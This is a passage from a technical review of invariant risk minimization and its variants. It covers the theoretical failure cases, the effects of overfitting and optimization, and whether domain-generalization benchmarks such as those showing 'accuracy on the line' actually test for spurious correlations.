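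Kamath and colleagues also found a case where full IRM picks the wrong rule. Two features each have an invariant relationship with the label, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first is informative equally often in every environment, so its loss is always 0.47. The second is informative more often than that in the training environments, so its loss there is lower and IRM selects it. In other environments it is informative less often, and its loss approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting 0. The invariant predictor that is best in training may not be best elsewhere, because its loss can change even when the feature's relationship with the label does not.

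### Reversing the condition

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to the way it enforces invariance. IRMv1 requires two averages to be equal within each environment but never compares environments, so both averages can change from one environment to the next. Their alternative, MRI, reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment, while MRI requires this of the average output for a given label. Under MRI, for example, cows should get the same average score in every environment.

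The practical version, MRI-v1, requires the average of f·y to be the same in every environment. In the two-input example, this average is 0.8w₁ + b · w₂, which is the same at b = 0.6 and b = 0.5 only if w₂ = 0. The rule that IRMv1 wrongly accepted has averages of 0.70 and 0.67, so it violates this condition. The condition is also linear in the weights, so linear regression has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point.

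Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear model if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ in a generic way. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they do not assume normally distributed noise or two classes, but they require the same number of environments. The method also assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment, so it would not suit data from clinics where the disease is common in one and rare in another.

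They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. They enforced each condition with the usual penalty and, separately, with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second term that keeps growing while the condition is unmet.

| Method | Test loss | Test accuracy |
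|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.40 | 86% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM on data without the spurious correlation | 0.24 | 94% |

MRI-v1 has the lower losses, as the theory predicts, but the augmented Lagrangian raised IRMv1's accuracy from 52% to 91% without changing its condition. For accuracy on this task, how the condition was enforced mattered more than the choice of condition.

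MRI-v1 did not improve accuracy on photographs. Huh and Baidya trained a small network to tell birds from people in VLCS, and opossums from raccoons in Terra Incognita. On VLCS, ERM scored 75%, IRMv1 74% and MRI-v1 71%. On Terra Incognita, they scored 39%, 38% and 36%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. MRI-v1 did have a lower test loss than ERM on both datasets, at 0.64 compared with 0.92 on VLCS and 1.30 compared with 1.52 on Terra Incognita. But a model that always gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the improvement may mostly reflect less confident mistakes. Huh and Baidya attribute the weak results to environments that overlap too little.

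### Limited samples

All the proofs so far assume unlimited data from each environment. With a finite sample, even a truly invariant relationship looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Both IRM and its linear version find the invariant rule in this case. When Kamath and colleagues shift the percentages by half a percentage point or less, to imitate sampling error, shape agrees with the label 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time, so the best weight on shape becomes 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. No single weight is optimal in all three environments, and the only rule that meets the linear condition exactly is to predict 0 for every image.

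Sampling error is typically half a point with about 7,500 images per environment, so this much noise is realistic. IRMv1 tolerates it when the penalty weight is moderate, because a penalty permits small violations. But as the weight grows, the solution jumps to predicting 0. A weight large enough to remove the spurious feature may therefore also remove the invariant one.

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace the exact condition with a tolerance ε and calculate how much data is then enough.

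In the first, the whole input undergoes only a covariate shift, so ERM and IRM have the same target. To come within ν of the lowest possible error, with a probability of failure of at most δ, ERM needs at most

(8L²/ν²) · ln(2H/δ)

examples, where L is the largest possible loss and H is the number of predictors under consideration. For large H, the bound for IRM is the same except for a 4 in place of the 2. With a million predictors and δ = 5%, that is about 4% more examples. IRM therefore has no advantage in this situation.

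In the second situation, the spurious feature is an effect of the label, or a hidden factor influences both the feature and the label. ERM keeps using the spurious feature no matter how much data it has. IRM comes within a distance √ε of the correct weights once it has a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. IRM therefore improves on ERM by being able to reach the correct solution, not by reaching the same solution with fewer examples.

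This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models. For a polynomial of degree p in n inputs, the required number of environments grows in proportion to nᵖ. A quadratic in 100 inputs would therefore require on the order of 10,000 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on coloured digits, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In a covariate-shift version, the label is the digit's true class, and colour correlates with it only because of how they selected the images. IRM and ERM did about equally well on this version, but IRM did better on the original Colored MNIST, where colour depends on the label. When colour depended on label noise, IRM's error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, though 45% is barely better than guessing. Photographs that people have labelled reliably most resemble the covariate-shift version, so these results agree with the near-ties on most image benchmarks.

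### Overlap and the information bottleneck

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) examines why IRM fails when the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label, as an animal's shape does if people can always name the animal from it. The paper shows that classification is fundamentally harder than regression in this case.

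In linear regression, data from a narrow range can determine the relationship everywhere. If Y = 2X for X between 0 and 1, the same line predicts Y at X = 100. In classification, the label depends on which side of a boundary an example falls. If all the training examples have X below 1 or above 2, the boundary could be anywhere between, so no method can tell the label at X = 1.5. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in all new environments when the training data leave such a gap. A guarantee requires support overlap, which means that every value the invariant features take in a new environment also occurred in training, though the values may occur in different proportions.

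Even with this overlap, IRM can fail because of the spurious features. Suppose shape is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and background usually has the same value but sometimes has the opposite sign. The rule "cow if shape + 0.9 × background is positive" makes no mistakes in any training environment, because shape always outweighs background. No other classifier can do better in any of these environments, so the rule meets IRM's condition. Adding environments of the same kind does not help. If a new environment has a camel against an unusually green background, with a value of +2, the score is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 and the rule classifies the camel as a cow.

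The general theorem covers linear classifiers judged by their error rate. Both ERM and IRM succeed if all combinations of invariant and spurious features in a new environment also occur in training, and both fail if the spurious features take new values. IRM therefore has no advantage over ERM in either case when the invariant features are fully informative.

Their fix is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting the label well. Suppose the two animals are equally common and the background matches the animal 90% of the time. Shape and background each carry 1 bit of information alone and about 1.47 bits together. Background alone predicts the wrong label 10% of the time, while shape predicts it perfectly with or without the background. The bottleneck therefore selects shape alone.

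Entropy, the measure of information used here, is hard to minimize directly in a network. Ahuja and colleagues therefore penalize the variance of the network's output, which limits its entropy. The full objective, IB-IRM, is

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (IRMv1 penalty) + γ · (variance of Φ) ],

and IB-ERM is the same without the IRMv1 penalty.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-ERM and IB-IRM both succeed when the invariant features are fully informative, even if the spurious features take new values. The proof assumes that the invariant features overlap between training and test environments and leave a gap between the classes, and that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. When the invariant features are only partly informative, as in the original Colored MNIST, the invariance condition becomes necessary. A spurious feature may then predict the label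 better than the invariant ones while carrying less information, so the bottleneck alone would select it. For linear regression with enough environments, they prove that IRM and IB-IRM succeed in this case, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. IB-IRM is therefore the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases.

The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
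|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, covariate shift | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO, everyday objects | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

Results on the two digit datasets fit the theory well. The bottleneck produces the improvement on the first, and the IRMv1 penalty produces most of it on the second. However, IB-IRM is less dependable than the theory implies. On a synthetic version of the cow and camel problem, its error was 0% with three training environments but 43% with six, while IB-ERM's error was at most 2% in both. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning could help IB-IRM where it falls behind IB-ERM.

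On the two photographic datasets, the bottleneck improved on ERM by 6.6 and 9 points, more than most invariance objectives have achieved. But IB-ERM did best on both, and adding the IRMv1 penalty to it lowered accuracy. The gain therefore came from compression, not from comparing environments. It may also be smaller than it looks, since IB-ERM beat ERM by only 1.3 points on Terra Incognita in the reproduction mentioned earlier.

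## The view that large networks escape the penalty

The failures in the previous section persist even with unlimited data. According to a second explanation, the objective may be sound, but a large network can fit every example in a real, finite training set, and the penalty then has almost no effect.

### How the penalty vanishes

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the network's output. The margin of an example, m = y · f(x), is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, is

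ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The IRMv1 penalty depends on how this loss changes when a number w multiplies every output. For one example, the slope at w = 1 is

−m / (1 + eᵐ).

If every example has a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13, the slope is −0.24, and the penalty, which is the square of the average slope, is 0.06. If every example has a margin of 10, the loss is 0.00005, the slope is −0.0005, and the penalty is 0.0000002. The calculation uses only the margins, so the penalty is just as small whether the network recognized the animals, used the backgrounds, or memorized individual photographs.

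In Colored MNIST, a large network could predict labels from colour and memorize the exceptions, which make up 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. The table compares such a network with simpler ones, using averages over the two environments.

| Network | Training loss | Penalty on training images | Penalty on new images from the same environments |
|---|---|---|---|
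| shape only, 75% confident | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| colour only, 85% confident | 0.42 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| colour, exceptions memorized, margin 5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| colour, exceptions memorized, margin 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 | 2.5 |

With a penalty weight of 100,000, as in the original code, the weighted penalty is about 750 for the second network and 112 for the third, so both score worse on IRMv1 than the network that uses shape. The last network has a weighted penalty of only 0.02 and scores better than the network that uses shape. A larger weight doesn't solve the problem, because increasing the margin from 10 to 15 makes the penalty about 10,000 times smaller.

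The last column suggests a solution, which is to compute the penalty on new images. The memorized answers don't help there, so the network gets every exception wrong with great confidence, and the penalty is large. A predictor with no errors in any environment is invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues said, but this network is error-free only on its training sample.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove a more general version in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as w changes. This is because a curve that never drops below zero can't be steep where it is almost zero, unless it bends sharply. The training loss only has to be low, so if the environments are similar, a spurious feature that predicts the labels very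 well in all of them may be enough to keep the penalty small.

Lin, Dong and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) that overfitting is the main reason IRM performs poorly with deep networks, and show that IRM reduces to ERM when a network overfits. Networks do fit real training sets closely enough for this to happen, as the standard network did on Waterbirds.

### When fitting every example rules out invariance

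A vanishing penalty leaves open the possibility that training finds an invariant network by luck, or that a different penalty works better. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings neither can happen. They study interpolation, which means fitting every training example, in a linear model with two environments:

x = y · μ_c + θ · y · μ_s + noise.

The core signal μ_c is the same in every environment. The spurious signal μ_s is perpendicular to it, and its strength θ, between −1 and 1, depends on the environment. In this setting, several notions of invariance, including class-conditional matching and equal risks, reduce to requiring that the classifier ignore μ_s. Wald and colleagues judge a classifier by its robust error, its error rate at the worst value of θ.

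They prove that, for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error as low as desired.
2. A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that fits all of them.
3. Any learned classifier that fits all the training examples with at least a given margin has a robust error of 50% or more.

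The third statement applies to every learning algorithm, and the required margin can be arbitrarily small. The classifier μ_c fits the training data and ignores μ_s, but no algorithm can use that data to reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit.

When dimensions far outnumber examples, the noise in each example is almost perpendicular to the noise in all the others. To fit an example with a clear margin, the classifier has to include some of that example's own noise in its weights. It does this by adding a multiple of the whole example, signal included. If θ is 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, each example from A therefore also adds some of μ_s to the weights. These contributions would cancel only if the multiples for A's examples summed to zero, but fitting those examples requires a clearly positive sum.

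The two-stage algorithm avoids this by enforcing invariance on data that it has not already fitted. It splits each environment's data in half and uses the first halves to train one classifier per environment. On the second halves it learns only two numbers, the weights for combining the two classifiers, and requires positive examples to get the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in A and 0.5 in B, the two classifiers are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. Weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious signal and leave 0.5μ_c. Two numbers are far too few to memorize the second halves, so the constraint keeps its force. (Retraining only a network's last layer, discussed later, also avoids refitting the whole network.)

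Wald and colleagues simulated this model with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL, MMD and group DRO all had clearly lower robust error than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, all of them began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1 was almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not fit the training data perfectly and stayed robust.

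They also tested a fairness penalty on Waterbirds, using random features computed from a pretrained network. The penalty was meant to equalize how often the classifier missed a bird on land and on water backgrounds. The penalty worked with few features but stopped working at around 1,000, where the classifier began to fit every training image. In the two-stage version, it reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

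The theorem applies only to linear classifiers, and only for some combinations of signal strength, sample size and dimension. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers, but that remains a conjecture. They also left a thorough test of the two-stage method on real data to later work.

### Repairs aimed at overfitting

Lin, Dong and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian IRM, is less prone to overfitting because it calculates the penalty from a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains that if a given set of features is invariant, the distribution of classifiers that suit those features should be the same in every environment.

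Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that large networks are easier to train, but that the overfitting they allow destroys IRM's ability to generalize. Their method learns a mask that filters out some of the features. *RELand* (2023), a project on estimating landmine risk, uses a compact model from the start.

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods with a new one, BLOC-IRM, which fits a separate classifier to each environment, averages them, and penalizes the features if the average is not optimal in every environment. On Colored MNIST, nearly all the methods lost accuracy when the network's layers were wider than the usual 390 units, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Above 800 units, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM lost the least accuracy.

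The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over several test environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | Sparse IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with added colour | 41.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Objects with an added digit | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
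| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

In the first two rows, where researchers added the spurious feature to the images, IRMv1 already beats ERM by more than 20 points, and the repairs add at most about two more. In the other three rows, no method beats ERM by more than one point. The CelebA result is the most surprising of these because invariance methods should handle this kind of shift. The faces are real photographs, but Zhang, Sharma and colleagues selected them so that the strength of the correlation between hair colour and smiling differed in each environment.

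Yoshida and Slavakis tried to compensate for training environments that lack diversity. Their penalty squares each example's slope before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages the slopes within an environment and then squares the result. This change lets them extrapolate the penalty to more extreme mixtures of environments, as V-REx does with risks. One version penalizes the worst such mixture, and another adds the variance of the penalty across environments.

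In a linear test with two environments, making the environments more alike raised IRMv1's error in the weights on the true causes from 0.49 to 1.42. The worst-mixture version lowered these errors to 0.22 and 1.01, so it helped but could not replace real diversity between environments. The new penalty doesn't solve the basic problem with memorization either. If every training example has a margin of 10, this penalty is also only 0.0000002 in every environment, and its variance is zero.

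They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on images. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% for IRMv1 and from 66.5% to 69.0% for Bayesian IRM. On PACS, it raised IRMv1 from 75.5% to 75.9%, below ERM's 76.7%. On VLCS, it left IRMv1 at 58.4%, compared with 57.7% for ERM. BLOC-IRM, which had narrowly beaten ERM in its original paper, scored 71.3% on PACS and 51.2% on VLCS, more than five points below ERM on both.

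These results also count against the strongest form of the overfitting explanation. IRMv1 beat ERM by 34 points with ResNet-18, which is much larger than the network in the original Colored MNIST experiment. During the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's training penalty came close to zero while its test accuracy stayed below that of the new versions. So a near-zero penalty is a poor sign of invariance, but a large network trained with IRMv1 does not necessarily perform like one trained with ERM.

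### The conflict between penalty and accuracy

If the penalty vanishes, IRM should score the same as ERM, so a vanishing penalty can't explain why IRM scored less than half as high as ERM on the WILDS camera and cell data. Training difficulties may better explain those results.

One is the collapse described earlier, in which a heavy penalty holds all the outputs near zero. It is hard to escape because, by the slope formula, the penalty is zero at a margin of zero and grows until the margin reaches about 1.28. Huh and Baidya's results fit this explanation. On all three of their classification tasks, IRMv1 with the usual penalty ended with a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as a constant 50% guess. With the augmented Lagrangian, its training loss fell to between 0.17 and 0.62, so the networks could learn the tasks.

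Batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, also matters. The original IRM code used all 50,000 Colored MNIST images at every step, and most later papers did the same. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found that batches of about 1,000 raised the average accuracy of seven invariance methods from 67.0% to 68.4%, probably because random variation between batches helps training escape poor solutions. Smaller batches also narrowed the range of accuracies across methods from 65.4–67.9% to 67.7–68.8%, so part of the published ranking reflected batch size.

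They also tested each network in 19 environments, in which colour agreed with the label from 5% to 95% of the time. In the usual test environment, with full batches, IRM games came first, Fishr second and IRMv1 last. On average across all 19, IRMv1 came first and IRM games last. The accuracy of IRM games varied by almost nine points between its best and worst environments.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, trace the difficulty to a conflict between lowering the training loss and lowering the invariance penalty. Across several invariance objectives and penalty weights, they found that the gradients of the two often point in different directions. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is better on one goal without being worse on the other. Minimizing the sum of the loss and a weighted penalty, as IRMv1 does, cannot reach every such solution.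 Suppose three solutions have losses of 0, 0.6 and 1 and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0. All three are Pareto optimal, but for any weight, the first or the third has a lower weighted sum than the second.

Their method, PAIR, starts with ordinary training and then adjusts the weights at every step to approach a chosen balance between the goals. It also adds the V-REx penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties together exclude the non-invariant rules that IRMv1 alone accepts in Kamath and colleagues' two-input problems.

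PAIR scored 69.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 67.3% for IRMv1 and 65.8% for the same two penalties with fixed weights. The next table gives results for five WILDS datasets; higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | Both penalties, fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Toxic comments | worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
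| Satellite images | worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.0 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Camera traps | macro F1 | 30.8 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Cells | accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

PAIR improves greatly on IRMv1, so poor optimization probably accounts for much of IRMv1's worst results. On the camera and cell data, however, PAIR only narrows the gap with ERM, which still does better. Its 3.7-point lead over ERM on tumours is well within the variation between runs of about 7 points, and the toxic-comment data contain no new environments. The 3.2-point gain on satellite images is the clearest of the five. On a sixth dataset, for estimating wealth from satellite images, the difference between PAIR and ERM is within noise.

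Chen and colleagues also used the penalties, together with validation accuracy, to choose among trained networks. For IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2%. On Terra Incognita, IRMv1's accuracy at its worst location rose from 35.6% to 37.0%, but its average accuracy over the four locations fell from 44.9% to 41.1%.

### Starting from a rich set of features

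The dependence on when the penalty starts suggests another remedy. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou found that all nine methods they tried on Colored MNIST failed when training began from random weights, at every penalty weight they tested. Ordinary training beforehand gives the network some features to work with, but they may be mostly the spurious ones. They argue that the network should first learn a wide range of useful features, so that the penalty only has to select among them. Their procedure, nicknamed Bonsai, works as follows:

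1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then divide the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network to keep the error low in both groups. Because the first network's features fail on one of the groups, the second has to find others. Further rounds can repeat this with more groups.
3. Train a single network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, so that its representation contains all their features.

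An invariance method can then either keep training this representation or freeze it and train only the final classifier. On Colored MNIST, six invariance methods scored between 43.9% and 54.0% when started from random weights, and between 50.7% and 69.3% when started after ordinary training. With the frozen rich representation, all six scored between 68.4% and 70.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou used test data to choose the settings in each case. They note that this favours starting from ordinary training, because the results then depend so much on how long that training lasts.

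Freezing the features worked slightly better than training them further for most methods, which fits the earlier finding that the penalties cannot keep even a correct network from coming to rely on colour. The penalties still mattered, since ERM, which has no penalty, scored only 35.6% on the same frozen features.

The results on natural data were different. The tumour dataset from WILDS has about 300,000 training images from three hospitals. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou chose settings on images from a fourth hospital and tested on images from a fifth. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

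| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 70.2 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| rich features, two rounds | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| rich features, two rounds, frozen | 78.6 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| rich features, three rounds, frozen | 73.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |

The third round produced weaker features and lowered accuracy, so the number of rounds must also be chosen. Two rounds with freezing gave some of the largest gains of any repair on natural data, and cut the variation between runs from about 6–13 points to 2–3. But ERM gained 8.4 points from the new features without a penalty, and adding a penalty improved its accuracy by less than a point.

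## The view that the benchmarks do not test for spurious correlations

A third explanation is that most benchmarks contain no shift that penalizes a network for using spurious features. ERM would then do well on them even compared with a method that removed every such feature. Under the earlier explanations, the benchmark scores are valid and the fault lies in the objectives or in how networks are trained on them.

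### Accuracy on the line

The argument starts from a regularity that at first seemed to be evidence against invariance methods. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern vision networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, measured accuracy on held-out data from the first and on data from the second, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, so that the same gain in accuracy spans more of the axis near 100% than near 50%.

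On most pairs, the points fell close to a rising straight line, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. The table shows how well a straight line fits, measured by R². An R² of 1 means that the line predicts one accuracy from the other perfectly.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
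| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

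In tests on several of these shifts, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

A harmful spurious correlation should make the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy slope downwards. If backgrounds swap between the training and test data, for example, a model that relies more on the background does better in distribution and worse out of distribution. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, note that earlier studies almost never found this. They quote a large study by Wenzel and colleagues: "We did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-line*, describe accuracy on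 the line as useful for model selection, because the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is the most likely to do best on new data. On this view, there is little reason to use an objective that gives up in-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues were more cautious. They left open whether robustness methods could improve on ERM and reported exceptions. On the Camelyon17 tumour data, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at a new hospital.

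### What a test must contain

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that accuracy on the line is a sign of a poor test. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data, including spurious ones, still does well on the test data. A method cannot score better on such a benchmark by dropping a spurious feature. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same authors, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one condition for a good test, which is that the spurious correlation must be reversed in the test environment or its signal must be weak enough relative to the noise.

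An invented example shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose every model correctly classifies the 60% of photographs that show the animal clearly. In the other 40%, the animal is too obscured to recognize. In training, the background matches the label in 90% of both the clear and the obscured photographs. ERM uses the background to classify the obscured animals, while an invariant model ignores it and guesses. A third model uses the background for half of the obscured animals and guesses the rest.

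| Model | Background agrees 90% (training) | Background agrees 70% | Background agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96% | 88% | 64% |
| half reliant on background | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| invariant | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the 70% test, the background still helps, so ERM beats the invariant model by 8 points. This happens even though the shift looks serious, with a much weaker correlation and an 8-point drop in ERM's accuracy. The ranking is the same as in training, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In the 10% test, the ranking reverses and the invariant model wins by 16 points. A benchmark made only of tests like the first would show ERM ahead of a perfect invariance method.

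This explanation therefore accounts for something that the vanishing penalty does not, namely that invariance methods often score somewhat below ERM.

ERM can do worse than a model that uses stable features even when the spurious correlation does not fully reverse. Suppose instead that the animal's shape is visible in every photograph but indicates the correct label only 80% of the time. ERM then follows the background whenever the two disagree, because the background was right 90% of the time in training. In the 70% test, ERM scores 70%, while a model that uses shape scores 80%. The correlation is still positive but too weak to justify the weight that ERM gives it. The same drop from 90% to 70% can therefore favour either model, depending on how well the stable features predict the label.

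Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions for a good test hold, but in practice the pattern also depends on which models are plotted. In the first example, suppose three models all rely fully on the background but recognize the animal in 50%, 60% and 70% of the photographs. They score 95%, 96% and 97% in training, and 55%, 64% and 73% in the 10% test. Test accuracy rises with training accuracy even though the background misleads all three. The plot can reveal the harm only if the models differ in how much they use the background.

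Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed downward slopes for this kind of reason. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each one to depend on different features. For most of the ten networks, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, at least over part of the range. The penalized models made the pattern much clearer because they covered a wider range of accuracies. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the unpenalized models trained for ten passes on a single chart, the slope vanished and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

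### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, which makes them misspecified by their criterion. According to Stanford HAI's article about this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS.

The next table applies the same criterion to measurements from other studies. The correlations for PACS, Terra Incognita and the chest X-rays come from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

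| Test | Relation between the two accuracies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, CIFAR-10.2, satellite images | almost perfect rising line | fails |
| PACS, tested on sketches | correlation of 0.81 | fails |
| Terra Incognita, tested on one location | correlation of 0.89 | fails |
| chest X-rays from a new hospital system | correlation of 0.86 | fails |
| Camelyon17 | no line, or a falling one | passes in some studies |
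| research abstracts from another period | falling | passes |
| Waterbirds, worst group | falling | passes |
| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | falling, by design | passes |

Camelyon17 is a borderline case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 944 models on it and classify it as showing accuracy on the line. But they use that term for any correlation above 0.3, a threshold much lower than the near-perfect correlations in most of Miller and colleagues' results.

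Whether a dataset tests for spurious correlations also depends on which environments are used for training and which for testing. Terra Incognita shows a strong correlation when three locations are used for training and the fourth for testing, but Wenzel and colleagues found no clear trend between one pair of its locations. Colored MNIST is no longer difficult if the relationship between colour and label is already reversed in one of the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that adding a training environment where colour usually contradicts the label brought accuracy in the worst environment close to the median. Adding one where colour still usually agrees with the label, but less often than before, left a large gap.

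Benchmarks that test for spurious correlations are necessary to show the value of invariance methods, but so far they have not been enough. The methods do beat ERM on Colored MNIST, given suitable model selection. But in the WILDS comparison, IRM and CORAL scored no better than ERM on Camelyon17. In Zhang, Sharma and colleagues' experiment with CelebA, no invariance method gained more than about one point, although the strength of a spurious correlation varied between environments.

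### Subsets that reverse the trend

Even when a whole test set shows accuracy on the line, part of it may not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training environments.
2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.
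4. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

correlation + λ · (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the subset close to the requested size. The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

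| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The reversals can be strong. On the chest X-rays, where models decide whether a scan shows any abnormality, the correlation is 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. On Terra Incognita, a subset of 1,000 photographs has a correlation of −0.77. This subset includes infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. The photographs left out look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

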